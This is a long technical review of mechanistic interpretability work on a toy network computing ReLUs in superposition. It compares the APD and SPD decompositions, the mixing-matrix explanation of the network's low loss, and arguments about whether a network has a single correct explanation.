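This is good evidence that SPD can keep a matrix whole when it has no parts to separate. W_out is a harder case, because training shaped its 50,000 weights for 100 different functions, while the identity matrix was only meant to do one thing. Bushnaq and colleagues compare W_out to the identity matrix, and even call the output weights in their deeper networks an "identity component". But a matrix could also stay whole because its parts interfere too much for the ablation test to separate them.

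### More layers

The two deeper networks learn the same task. One is the two-layer network from the APD experiments, and the other has 51 neurons in three layers of 17 and computes 102 mappings. APD worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers.

SPD again split the input weights by mapping. In both networks, each mapping had subcomponents in the input matrices of all the layers, and these used much the same neurons as the network itself. The output weights again had subcomponents, 50 in the first network and 51 in the second, that were all active on every input tested. SPD had far more subcomponents available than it needed, 400 per matrix for two layers and 500 for three, so a shortage of them cannot explain why it did not split the output weights by mapping.

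These results are less secure than the one-layer result. Bushnaq and colleagues report that they vary with the random seed, which sets the starting values for training, and suspect that some starting values were unlucky. In the small superposition models, the seed made no real difference. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions also tend to be slightly larger than the network's own, whereas they match in the one-layer and three-layer networks. Bushnaq and colleagues cannot explain this skew, but suggest that the settings may not have been ideal. The skew affects the input side, so it is not direct evidence against the reading of W_out, but it suggests that SPD had not fully reached the correct decomposition there.

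### The argument from noise

When Bushnaq and colleagues shared the paper on a forum in June 2025, a critic objected that SPD seemed to do nothing, and blamed the faithfulness loss. The critic argued that if a matrix handles more features than it has dimensions, SPD can only return the whole linear map, and if it handles fewer, SPD only finds the directions that were already there. The toy network appeared to show both cases. Reading 100 inputs from 1,000 dimensions is easy, and the interesting step is where 50 neurons produce 100 results. The critic thought that one learns nothing about that step from an undivided W_out.

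Bushnaq answered that the result depends on what comes after the matrix. A nonlinear function such as a ReLU can filter out small errors, and SPD will then usually find many parts. He mentioned a very preliminary result from a tiny language model, in which SPD found far more active subcomponents in one matrix than the matrix had rows or columns. The critic still worried that SPD might fail to divide any output matrix in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Everything that a transformer layer writes to the residual stream also has a direct path to the final output, with no neurons in between.

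Bushnaq thought the critic had this backwards. He argued that a network with a residual stream often does best to use W_out as one global linear map, because most alternatives add a lot of noise for little gain. If a network does use W_out that way, SPD should report it. When the critic asked what other kind of linear map there could be, Bushnaq described a sum of weights from different circuits, which are small networks that share the neurons of a larger one. He expected networks to build W_in this way, but mostly not W_out.

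Bushnaq himself had once assumed that the output matrix handles each circuit separately, as it does in the original construction from Apollo Research. There, the matrix recovers each circuit's result by averaging the neurons that the circuit uses, then applies the circuit's own output weights and writes the outcome to the residual stream. Bushnaq told the critic that this assumption was an error, and that Linda Linsefors, his co-author on *Circuits in Superposition 2*, had corrected him a couple of months earlier.

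The trouble is that circuits share neurons. When one circuit is active, the averages for many idle circuits pick up some of its activity, and the output matrix writes these false results to the stream as well. As *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains, a circuit's weights do not disappear when the circuit is idle. The next layer reads the false results along with the real ones. If nothing suppresses the errors, they grow in each layer by a factor of about

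√(Td/D)

where T is the number of circuits, d the number of neurons each circuit would need on its own, and D the number of neurons the large network has per layer. With four times as many circuit neurons as real ones, the errors would roughly double at every layer.

The corrected construction relies on the ReLU to stop this. A neuron that only idle circuits use stays at zero as long as the errors reaching it are small, so it passes nothing on. A ReLU directly follows W_in, but not W_out. A network could therefore plausibly pass the neurons' activity on unchanged, with the next layer's W_in picking out each result just before the next ReLU.

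This may not fully apply to the toy network. For simplicity, the networks in the corrected construction have no residual stream and therefore no separate output matrix, so the construction does not show that a single map is the best choice for such a matrix. *Circuits in Superposition 2* also warns that a network with only one layer of computation does not have to learn to reduce this noise. In the toy network, false results still raise the squared error, but they never reach a second set of neurons.

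The critic also doubted that interference is just noise in a network trained on real data, since training could arrange related features so that their overlap helps. Bushnaq agreed that the arrangement matters but denied that it could make interference between circuits helpful in general. He accepted evidence that the toy network does not perform computation in superposition, and said this made it a poorer test than the group had hoped.

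The exchange does extend the account to a prediction beyond the toy network. The critic described a language model that recognises more pairs of successive words than its residual stream has dimensions, and asked what SPD should find. Bushnaq's first thought was that it would find one component of W_in for each pair, active only on that pair. If he is right about both matrices, SPD should split a layer's input matrix into many small components, but often not its output matrix.

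Bushnaq and colleagues count agreement with this theory, unpublished at the time, as support for the SPD result. But they also thank Linsefors for corrections that helped them interpret the toy network. Since the theory had already shaped their reading of W_out, the agreement only weakly confirms that reading.

### Known ground truth

Bushnaq and colleagues say all their toy models have "known ground-truth mechanisms", and that SPD seems to find them in every case with only small errors. Goodfire likewise says the method has only been tried on models where the researchers know what to look for. However, the group was originally unsure about the ground truth for the output matrix, W_out.

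If nobody knew the correct decomposition of W_out beforehand, SPD's result on W_out cannot show that SPD gives correct answers. The reason to accept the result is that SPD did well on W_in and on the inserted identity matrix. That is reasonable, and probably enough to prefer SPD's result to that of APD, which failed on the identity matrix. But it is much weaker evidence than checking the result against a known answer.

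The same gap affects the last step, which groups the 50 subcomponents into one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues left the grouping informal because the right groups were known, but for W_out they were not. The evidence for grouping its subcomponents was that they are active together. SPD can distinguish two subcomponents by their use only if some input requires one and not the other, so subcomponents that are always required will end up in the same group regardless of what they do.

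In the two-layer network, Bushnaq and colleagues count the two layers' output matrices as a single component because they are active together, even though they have different effects. The first layer's output matrix writes to a stream that the second layer's neurons read, while the second layer's output matrix writes only to the final output.

The description-length formula justifies such a merger. But "one mechanism" then means only that the network never uses the parts separately. The parts may still do different jobs, although most readers would take the phrase to mean that they do one. This limitation of SPD may also apply to VPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026. In the discussion of VPD, one commenter doubts whether it could yet separate two circuits that are both active on nearly all data.

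For larger models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as one component. This test would detect a method that divides too much, but not one that merges too much. Inserting two unrelated maps that every input needs would not detect excessive merging either, because the description length is also shorter when the two maps are counted as one.

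## The view that the network does not do what both accounts assume

The per-mapping and whole-layer accounts disagree about W_out, but both assume that the layer computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues think it probably does not. They argue that the network beats the 0.0833 benchmark because the fixed embedding accidentally changed the task, and that it would have no advantage on the ReLUs alone.

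Bhagat and colleagues had posted their result online by the end of June 2025, the month of the SPD paper. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised the project, and they thank Bushnaq and Sharkey for their feedback, so the result did not come from outside critics.

### The mixing matrix

Because the embedding directions are not exactly perpendicular, the direct path adds a little cross-talk from every active input to the other outputs.

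Bhagat and colleagues write W_E with one row per input, the other way round from the formulas used so far, so the direct path becomes W_E W_Eᵀ x. The target for the whole network is x + ReLU(x). Subtracting the direct path from the target gives what the layer has to supply:

x + ReLU(x) − W_E W_Eᵀ x = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ

M is the mixing matrix. Its entry M_ij is the overlap between the directions of inputs i and j, with the sign reversed. The diagonal is zero because every direction has length one, and the other entries scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. At output i, the layer therefore has to produce

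ReLU(x_i) + Σ_j M_ij x_j

and the second term is there to cancel the cross-talk from the direct path.

Bhagat and colleagues call this a noisy label. The term can mislead, because M stays the same across examples and the layer can therefore learn it. One commenter on their post remarked that cleaning up after the embedding sounds like extra work but makes the problem easier. The reply was that it helps only because what needs cleaning up is the inputs themselves.

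The derivation also gives a simpler network to study. It has only a 50-by-100 input matrix and a 100-by-50 output matrix, with no residual stream or embedding, and is trained directly on ReLU(x) + Mx. With M calculated from a random embedding, the network reproduced the results of Braun and colleagues.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

When two mappings share a neuron equally and M is zero, the loss only ties with the benchmark. Adding a mixing term to the same example breaks the tie. Suppose that each output should also receive m times the other input. As before, the neuron writes to both outputs with weight a. When input 1 has a positive value x and input 2 is zero, the outputs should receive x and mx, but both receive ax. The squared error is

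((1 − a)² + (m − a)²) x²

which is smallest when a = (1 + m)/2. When x is negative, the neuron is silent and the missing mixing term costs m²x². Averaged over positive and negative inputs, the loss is

1/6 × [ (1 − m)²/2 + m² ]

When m is zero, the loss is 1/12, the benchmark. As m grows, the loss falls to 1/18 (about 0.056) at m = 1/3, then rises back to 1/12 at m = 2/3. For a neuron dedicated to input 1, the loss is 1/6 × [1/2 + 3m²/2], which rises with m, so mixing doesn't help it.

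The neuron does better because part of what it writes to the "wrong" output now matches the target there. The value of a can also be larger, rising from 1/2 to 2/3 at the best value of m. The trained network supplies a similar share of each ReLU, although a match with such a small example may be luck. A negative m would make this pairing worse, but 100 inputs can be combined in many ways, and training can find combinations for which M helps.

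### Training with and without mixing

Bhagat and colleagues trained their simplified network with several kinds of M. They gave every network 10,000 batches that contained at least one active input, so that networks with very sparse data did not get less training.

Like the embedding, a matrix of independent random numbers gave a loss below the benchmark on sparse inputs. A random matrix that was symmetric, as the real M is, matched the original almost exactly. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the benchmark on sparse inputs.

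They then trained separate networks with mixing strengths from 0 to 0.08, where the strength is the standard deviation of the entries of a random M. The loss fell almost linearly at first, reached its lowest point near 0.03 and then rose. The loss curve in the two-input example has the same shape. If the network's low loss came from an efficient way of computing ReLUs, weakening the mixing should have left most of the advantage in place.

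The original embedding produces mixing of almost exactly the best strength. Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence, because Braun and colleagues picked a stream of 1,000 dimensions for unrelated reasons. It may not be entirely a coincidence. Braun and colleagues had avoided narrower streams because those did worse, so they may have tuned the mixing without knowing it was there. In a stream of 200 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.07, well past the low point of the curve.

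Widening the stream to 10,000 dimensions would be another check. The overlaps would shrink to about 0.01, which should lower the loss further if cross-talk is simply a nuisance, but raise it towards the benchmark if the mixing explanation is right.

The remaining objection was a hypothesis that Bhagat and colleagues attribute to the APD paper. It holds that training needs the residual stream to reach a good solution, but that the stream is not what makes the solution good. If so, a network that has already found the solution should keep its low loss on a clean task. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then switched it to M = 0 and continued training. The loss immediately jumped to the benchmark or above it.

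In an outside assessment in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that these results connect the low loss to mixing, but note that the curves come from single runs without reported seeds or error bars. This is a fair criticism of the curves' exact shape, but it matters less for the main result, because several different tests agree and the clean task has been tried again. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, trained with squared error and also got a network that computes half of the ReLUs and ignores the rest. Their later network, which does share its neurons on the clean task, needed a different loss.

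### Does sharing have to beat the benchmark?

Bhagat and colleagues reason that a network computing in superposition should beat the benchmark even when M is zero. Later work makes this doubtful for networks trained with squared error. In July 2026, Linda and Phil argued that squared error gives a network no incentive to use superposition at all. (Linda is Linda Linsefors, who had corrected Bushnaq about output matrices.)

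They consider features that are either on or off and ask how well a linear readout can recover them from fewer neurons than features. With three features in two dimensions, the best superposition points the features to the corners of a triangle. When one feature is on and the readout has strength a, the squared error is (1 − a)² for that feature and a²/4 for each of the other two. The lowest possible total is 1/3. Representing two features perfectly and ignoring the third also gives an average error of 1/3. With four features in three dimensions, both methods give an error of 1/4. Superposition with randomly chosen directions gives a larger error than ignoring the extra features.

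Linda and Phil expect the tie to hold in general when one feature is on at a time, but they have not proved it. They also trained small linear networks with four losses, and squared error was the only one that produced no consistent arrangement of the features when one feature was on at a time. If sharing can at best tie, anything else in the setup that slightly disfavours sharing will push training towards dedicated neurons.

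The failure to beat the benchmark at M = 0 is weaker evidence against computation in superposition than it first appears. It does establish that the low loss depended on M. But the original network does share its neurons, and it computes well over half of the ReLU for each mapping, which someone could reasonably call computing 100 functions badly. The sharing is worthwhile because of M, whereas a good test network would be one in which the functions themselves make it worthwhile.

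### What the neurons read and write

The trained weights also reflect M. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. In the two-input example, M has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues m and −m. The shared neuron reads and writes along (1, 1), the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

Bhagat and colleagues found a similar pattern in the trained network, where the directions that neurons read from and write to lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. The fit was slightly better with the top 50 singular vectors of I + M, the directions along which that matrix acts most strongly.

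They also removed the ReLU and passed each of these 100 vectors through W_in and W_out. About the first 50 came out pointing in almost the same direction as they went in. After that, the similarity dropped sharply, even though M's singular values decline smoothly.

The number of neurons can explain the break. For a single positive input, if the neurons' reading weights are non-negative, the layer acts as a linear map of rank at most 50, but it should match I + M. It has to leave out about 50 of the 100 directions, and leaving out the weakest ones adds the least error. When M is zero, all the directions are equally strong, so leaving out any 50 gives the same error, which is the tie again.

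Bhagat and colleagues suspect that the layer represents M plus a multiple of the identity matrix, with the identity part accounting for the ReLUs. In support, they found that the entries of W_out W_in correlate strongly with those of M, apart from a constant added along the diagonal. But W_in is mostly non-negative and both weight matrices have many entries near zero, so the solution is not simply a list of singular vectors.

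To test how much M explains, they built a network from it without any training. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. They used that non-negative factor as W_in. The network beat the benchmark over a range of mixing strengths, and its loss curve resembled that of the trained networks.

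This is good evidence that the weights of a sharing network can be derived from M alone, but the hand-built version does not describe the trained network well. It has a higher loss than the trained network, beats the benchmark over a narrower range, and has fewer weights near zero. Bhagat and colleagues also report that the correlation between its weights and M looks completely different. They found that lowering the rank of M could raise or lower the loss depending on the setting, but do not explain why.

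They say they did not fully reverse-engineer the network, and they invite others to finish. Follow-up work has mostly avoided the problem by studying networks without mixing. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues still described the full mechanism as unresolved.

### A second solution on dense inputs

How often the inputs are active also affects what the network learns. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks at many probabilities of an input being active, and tested each network on both sparse and dense inputs. Networks trained with each input active up to about 5 per cent of the time learned the familiar solution, which treats all 100 inputs alike and does worse as inputs become denser. Above about 20 per cent, the networks learned a different solution. It gives half of the inputs a neuron each and hardly responds to the others, but it still beats the benchmark on dense inputs.

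Their explanation is that the network imitates a bias, a constant added to an output. The network has no biases, but when many inputs are active, the combined activity of the neurons is fairly steady, so small positive output weights can add a roughly constant amount to each neglected output. If an input is always active, the average of its ReLU is 1/4, and guessing that value every time cuts the squared error from 0.167 to 0.104. When inputs are active 1 per cent of the time, the best constant is only 0.0025 and barely reduces the error.

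Bhagat and colleagues checked this by writing such weights by hand, with M set to zero. The resulting networks matched or beat the trained ones on dense inputs. They did not test the idea with mixing.

The comparison also explains why Braun and colleagues suspected that their solutions did not depend much on sparsity. Bhagat and colleagues explain that Braun's group had tested each network only at the probability it was trained on. As that probability increased, Braun's group moved from one solution to the other without noticing, so the overall curve looked as if sparsity mattered little.

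### What this means for the two decompositions

APD and SPD both produced tidy components for this network, but neither revealed the main source of its low loss. Braun and colleagues described each of their components as implementing x_i + ReLU(x_i) for one input. Someone who had only these components would have concluded that the network computes 100 functions efficiently.

Part of the reason is that both methods compare the decomposed network's output with the original network's output, never with the training target, so they have no information about why a set of weights had a low loss. They also leave the embedding alone, and M comes from the embedding.

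For mapping i, the neuron contributions add up to the diagonal entry of W_out W_in that connects input i to output i. M has zeros on its diagonal, so all of the mixing takes place in the off-diagonal entries, which the contributions omit. Both groups therefore checked their components with a measurement that could not have detected the mixing. Some of the output that a per-mapping component excludes as interference may also help cancel the cross-talk in the direct path.

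None of this makes either decomposition wrong. A decomposition describes what the trained weights do on given inputs, and it can do so accurately even if the assumption about their purpose is mistaken. When only input 7 is active, the layer uses only the part of W_in that reads input 7, whether training shaped that part to compute a ReLU or to fit M. The argument that W_out cannot be divided exactly by mapping also still holds, because it depends only on the neurons' activity patterns.

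Bushnaq's argument from noise is in a weaker position because it concerns the best way to use an output matrix in a network that computes in superposition. If, as Bushnaq has accepted, the toy network doesn't do this, the argument may still hold for other networks, but it gives no reason to expect an undivided W_out in this one. The critic who debated SPD with him identified another difference from ordinary networks. The toy network's embedding is fixed, so training can't change how the inputs interfere in the residual stream.

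The eigenvector result also raises a possibility that neither account considers. If the layer is organised around the directions of M, its natural parts may not correspond to mappings at all. Each direction combines many inputs, so almost any single input would use nearly all the directions. APD and SPD look for parts that are inactive most of the time, so neither could separate these parts.

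## The view that no single decomposition is the right one

There are now three ways to treat the toy network's output matrix: divide it by mapping, keep it whole, or divide it along the directions of the mixing matrix M. Some researchers doubt that there is a single answer to which is correct. One reason is that the evidence may fit several accounts equally well, so that nobody can tell which is true, a problem called non-identifiability. Another is that several accounts may be true together, because they describe the network at different levels or answer different questions. Philosophers of science call this view pluralism.

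Non-identifiability would leave APD and SPD in conflict with no way to decide between them, but if pluralism is right, the two may not conflict.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are either true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

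One common strategy for explaining a network's behaviour is to find a part of the network that reproduces it and then work out what that part computes. Another is to propose an algorithm and look for it in the network. When tried, neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several parts of the same network each reproduced its behaviour without error, a single part had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network.

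An invented network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(a + b), neuron 2 computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2.

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

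Two interpretations fit every row. In the first, neuron 1 detects that at least one input is on, and neuron 2 cancels the result when both are on. In the second, neuron 1 counts the inputs that are on, and neuron 2 subtracts two when the count reaches two.

An intervention can distinguish the counting interpretation from the detector interpretation. Suppose we turn on one input but set neuron 1 to 2, the value it has when both inputs are on. The output is then 2, as the counting interpretation predicts. Under the detector interpretation, 1 and 2 are the same signal, so the output should be 1. But if we only need a true-or-false answer, we only check whether the output is above one half, and both interpretations predict that correctly. The number of explanations that fit therefore depends on how closely they have to match the output.

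### Many circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In this research, a circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that can perform a task when the other connections are switched off. The model's main task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name.

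They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits gave the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 per cent of the total, and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the connections that appeared in either circuit. On eight other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1 to 11 per cent, and every circuit was at least 91 per cent accurate. After 20 searches on the name task, only 11 of 7,382 connections had appeared in every circuit.

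Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible combinations. If the model's answer depends on the sum of many small contributions, many different selections of those contributions will have nearly the same sum. The small differences between these sums do not change the answer as long as the right name scores clearly higher than the others.

However, the two circuits seem less independent than their overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance, but the circuits share 96 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give, even though more than nine-tenths of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the connections outside both circuits interfere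 with the second circuit.

Another of their results points to a common core. Three connections alone were enough to get 86.7 per cent of the names right. Removing any one of the three from the full model hardly reduced its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. Chen and colleagues emphasise that no single connection is indispensable, but the same figures show that the model needs at least two of the three to stay accurate.

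When they excluded all three, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good circuits when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks. This fits the argument in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. A circuit for the whole task would then be a mixture of mechanisms, and two such circuits can differ without contradicting each other.

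The overlap also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues first required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, and the least similar pair overlapped by 34 per cent. When they required only the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4 per cent. They suspect that the stricter requirement keeps connections that have little to do with the task. Even so, the difference suggests that stricter requirements leave fewer possible explanations.

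### One mechanism behind several circuits

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this on five Pythia language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). (Jingcheng Niu also worked on the GPT-2 paper.) Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model was supposed to produce the target next. Only the frequency of the words varied. The 75 circuits they extracted overlapped by 37 to 79 per cent on average, depending on the model, and those for rare words differed systematically from those for common words.

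The differences had almost no effect on what the circuits did. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band helped on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five test conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. In the same four models, Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the activity at the end of one prompt with activity from a prompt in another band. The model then gave the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time.

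To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The circuits for these two rules overlapped by only 21 per cent, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

Researchers have to make these comparisons connection by connection. Many studies instead keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any of them belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that doing so raised the apparent accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, which can hide differences between circuits.

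None of this refutes the GPT-2 result. The Pythia circuits overlapped far more to begin with, and no penalty reduced their overlap. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable, so a single shared mechanism cannot be assumed. Confidence seems to matter too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. In one of that paper's experiments, two standard kinds of ablation, setting neurons to zero and giving them activity from another input, produced results that disagreed completely for the same neurons.

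### From circuits to weights

Dividing a model's activity into features raises a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of features and describes a layer's activity using only a few of them at a time. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether such lists converge on one complete set of basic features. Adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved it, so the smaller list was incomplete. Features from larger autoencoders often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not basic. Leask suggests that researchers look for another method or choose a size that suits their task.

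APD and SPD are more constrained than these methods because their parts must add up to the network's weights. This narrows the choice of decomposition but does not make it unique. For example, SPD splits W_out into 50 pieces. For any 50 independent reading directions in the neurons' activity, exactly one set of writing vectors makes the pieces add up to W_out. A direction in 50 dimensions takes 49 numbers to specify, so we can freely vary 50 × 49 = 2,450 numbers while the sum stays the same.

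If all 50 pieces are fully active on every input, SPD's losses cannot distinguish between different sets of 50 pieces with the same sum. Given this non-identifiability, it is sensible to treat only the sum as meaningful, as the whole-layer account does. The dispute with the per-mapping account is harder to settle this way, because on that account the matrix divides into about 100 pieces, most of which are unnecessary on any given input.

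### Why there might be several right answers

Non-identifiability is a failure only if there is a single right decomposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is one. They object to the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", from Sharkey, Batson and colleagues' survey of open problems, because it assumes that a network has one natural set of parts regardless of what we want to explain.

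The argument draws on biology, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. One neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger process, while another may explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both describe mechanisms, and the smaller one is no more real than the larger one. Which description is more useful depends on the question.

Williams and colleagues think the same applies to neural networks. Someone who wants to control a model's output may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to know how the model will generalise. On this view, a larger autoencoder that splits features more finely is not necessarily a problem, since it may just describe the model in more detail. We should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

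There is a good case for tolerating both accounts of the toy network, because they serve different purposes. The per-mapping account is useful for finding the weights that deliver the right answer at output 42. Predicting everything the layer writes to the residual stream, including its errors, requires the whole matrix. Both aims are equally legitimate, and a researcher could reasonably use both accounts.

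Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also accept that there are several levels of explanation, but they treat the choice of level as a hypothesis to test. For example, an explanation may hold at the level of an algorithm even when the components that carry out the algorithm change. If so, the algorithm is the better level at which to look for the mechanism.

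### Choosing between accounts

Pluralism allows different answers only to different questions, and interventions can often show whether two accounts give different answers to the same question. Hu and colleagues give an example from research on mice. Before a delayed movement, a motor area on each side of the brain shows preparatory activity. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might be redundant, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the delay ended. The results suggested that the two sides are partly redundant, and that either can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

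Accounts can also be ranked by the length of their descriptions. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity alone did not single out one explanation, but the description-length formula behind APD scores the toy network's two accounts very differently. In the earlier example with one active input, the per-mapping description was 399 bits shorter.

However, the shorter description leaves out the interference at the other 99 outputs. If the interference is included, that description stays shorter only if the interference takes less than about 4 bits per output. At 8 bits per output, the precision used for component strengths in that example, the interference would take 792 bits and the whole-layer description would be shorter. The ranking therefore depends on how precisely we want to describe the interference, which the formula does not specify.

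A third option is to add constraints until only one decomposition remains. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, do this for transformers by treating the layers as successive moments in time. They describe the residual stream with a list of measurements and require the list to be closed, meaning that a layer's effect on any measurement can be expressed using the measurements on the list. A single matrix A then describes how the measurements change from one layer to the next.

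The eigenvalues of A do not depend on how the list is written, because rewriting it in different terms with an invertible matrix T turns A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that they can be estimated from M samples with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Of the three language models they tested, Qwen3-8B-Base matched this rate closely.

The directions associated with the eigenvalues were worse than principal components (the directions in which activity varies most) at predicting the effects of ablation on the name task. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues are uniquely identifiable but do not provide a readable decomposition.

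W_out already has a similar decomposition, which is unique if no two singular values are equal. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into 50 pieces whose reading directions are perpendicular to one another, as are their writing directions. But we impose this requirement, and there is no reason to expect the network's mechanisms to satisfy it.

The same caution applies to steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that many different vectors work about equally well, although assumptions such as sparsity can narrow them to one. Such an assumption helps only if it is true of the model, because otherwise the choice of vector just reflects the assumption.

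### Two levels or rival claims?

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To try out this definition, they wrote six methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They generated 100 networks for each method and compared the networks' internal activity. The average similarity score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

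As defined, the per-mapping and whole-layer accounts are not equivalent. In a network with 100 neurons, each dedicated to one mapping, the output matrix divides exactly by mapping, and no input with a single active value needs the whole matrix. That network fits the per-mapping account but not the whole-layer one. The identity matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues inserted into their superposition models is the opposite case, since every feature needs the whole matrix.

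The two accounts could still describe different levels of the same network, much as a neuron can be described as a whole or by its ion channels. Someone who holds the whole-layer account can accept that W_out divides into 100 pieces, one for each output, but denies that the network can do without 99 of them when only one input is active. The accounts therefore conflict over whether those pieces can be removed.

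Yet their supporters should agree that removing those 99 pieces takes away only the interference at the other outputs. The disagreement is over whether losing that interference counts as changing what the network does.

Pluralism helps here only if the two accounts address different questions. APD and SPD were designed to address the same one, since both are meant to find the parts that an input does not need. Their results for W_out can both be correct only if they allow different amounts of error, and then each result has to be reported with the amount it allows.

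## Must an explanation reproduce the network's interference?

Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. both compared their components with the network's neuron contributions and reported a good match. This comparison cannot show which account of W_out is right, because the network's neuron contributions are the same however W_out is divided.

### What neuron contributions leave out

The writing weight in each contribution comes from the complete W_out. If we split W_out into pieces that sum to it, the pieces' writing weights sum to the original weight, so the contributions stay the same.

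Bushnaq and colleagues also used the whole of W_out in their comparison for SPD, so it tests only W_in. Braun and colleagues took the reading and writing weights from the same component:

max over c of (W_U[i,:] W_out,c) ⊙ (W_in,c W_E[:,i])

Here W_in,c and W_out,c are component c's pieces of the two matrices. This score does change with the split, but it is unfair to the whole-layer account. If W_out is its own component, no component has pieces of both matrices, so every score is zero even when the components add up exactly to the network. The formula also leaves out what a component writes to outputs other than i, which is where the interference is.

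To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to remove pieces and look at the output. Both papers define a piece as unneeded if the output stays approximately the same without it, but neither definition specifies how close the outputs must be. Braun and colleagues add that in the theoretical constructions they rely on, the outputs should match up to an error that scales with the noise from superposition. By that standard, removing a piece may also remove some interference.

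### Three ways to split a small matrix

The invented network with three inputs and two neurons shows how much the assessment of an explanation depends on the standard used. Its task is to produce 1 at the output that matches the active input and 0 at the other two.

| Input set to 1 | Activity of the two neurons | Outputs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1, 0.75) |
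| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Each input gets the right value at its own output, and everything else is interference. (The interference at each output is much larger here than in the trained network.)

The per-mapping account suggests splitting W_out by rows, with one piece for each output. All three outputs are nonzero on every input, so reproducing all the outputs exactly always takes all three pieces. If we only want the right value at the matching output, one piece is enough.

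The whole-layer account corresponds to two pieces that are always in use, such as one for each neuron. Two pieces are enough for an exact match because W_out has rank two.

Another split fits neither account. One piece responds to the activity pattern of input 1 but not to that of input 2, and the other does the opposite. The first piece multiplies the two neurons' activities by 4/3 and −2/3 and adds the results. Input 1's pattern, (1, 0.5), gives 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, and input 2's pattern, (0.5, 1), gives 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. For input 1, the piece therefore writes 1, 0.5 and 0.75 to the three outputs, which is everything that input produces, including interference. The second piece multiplies the activities by −2/3 and 4/3, and writes 0.5, 1 and 0.75 for input 2. The two pieces add up to W_out. Input 3 activates both with strength 2/3, and their combined output is the correct (1, 1, 1).

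| Split of W_out | Standard | Pieces needed for input 1 | For input 2 | For input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By rows | Exact output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| By rows | Interference may go | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two pieces always in use | Exact output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| By the patterns of inputs 1 and 2 | Exact output | 1 | 1 | 2 |

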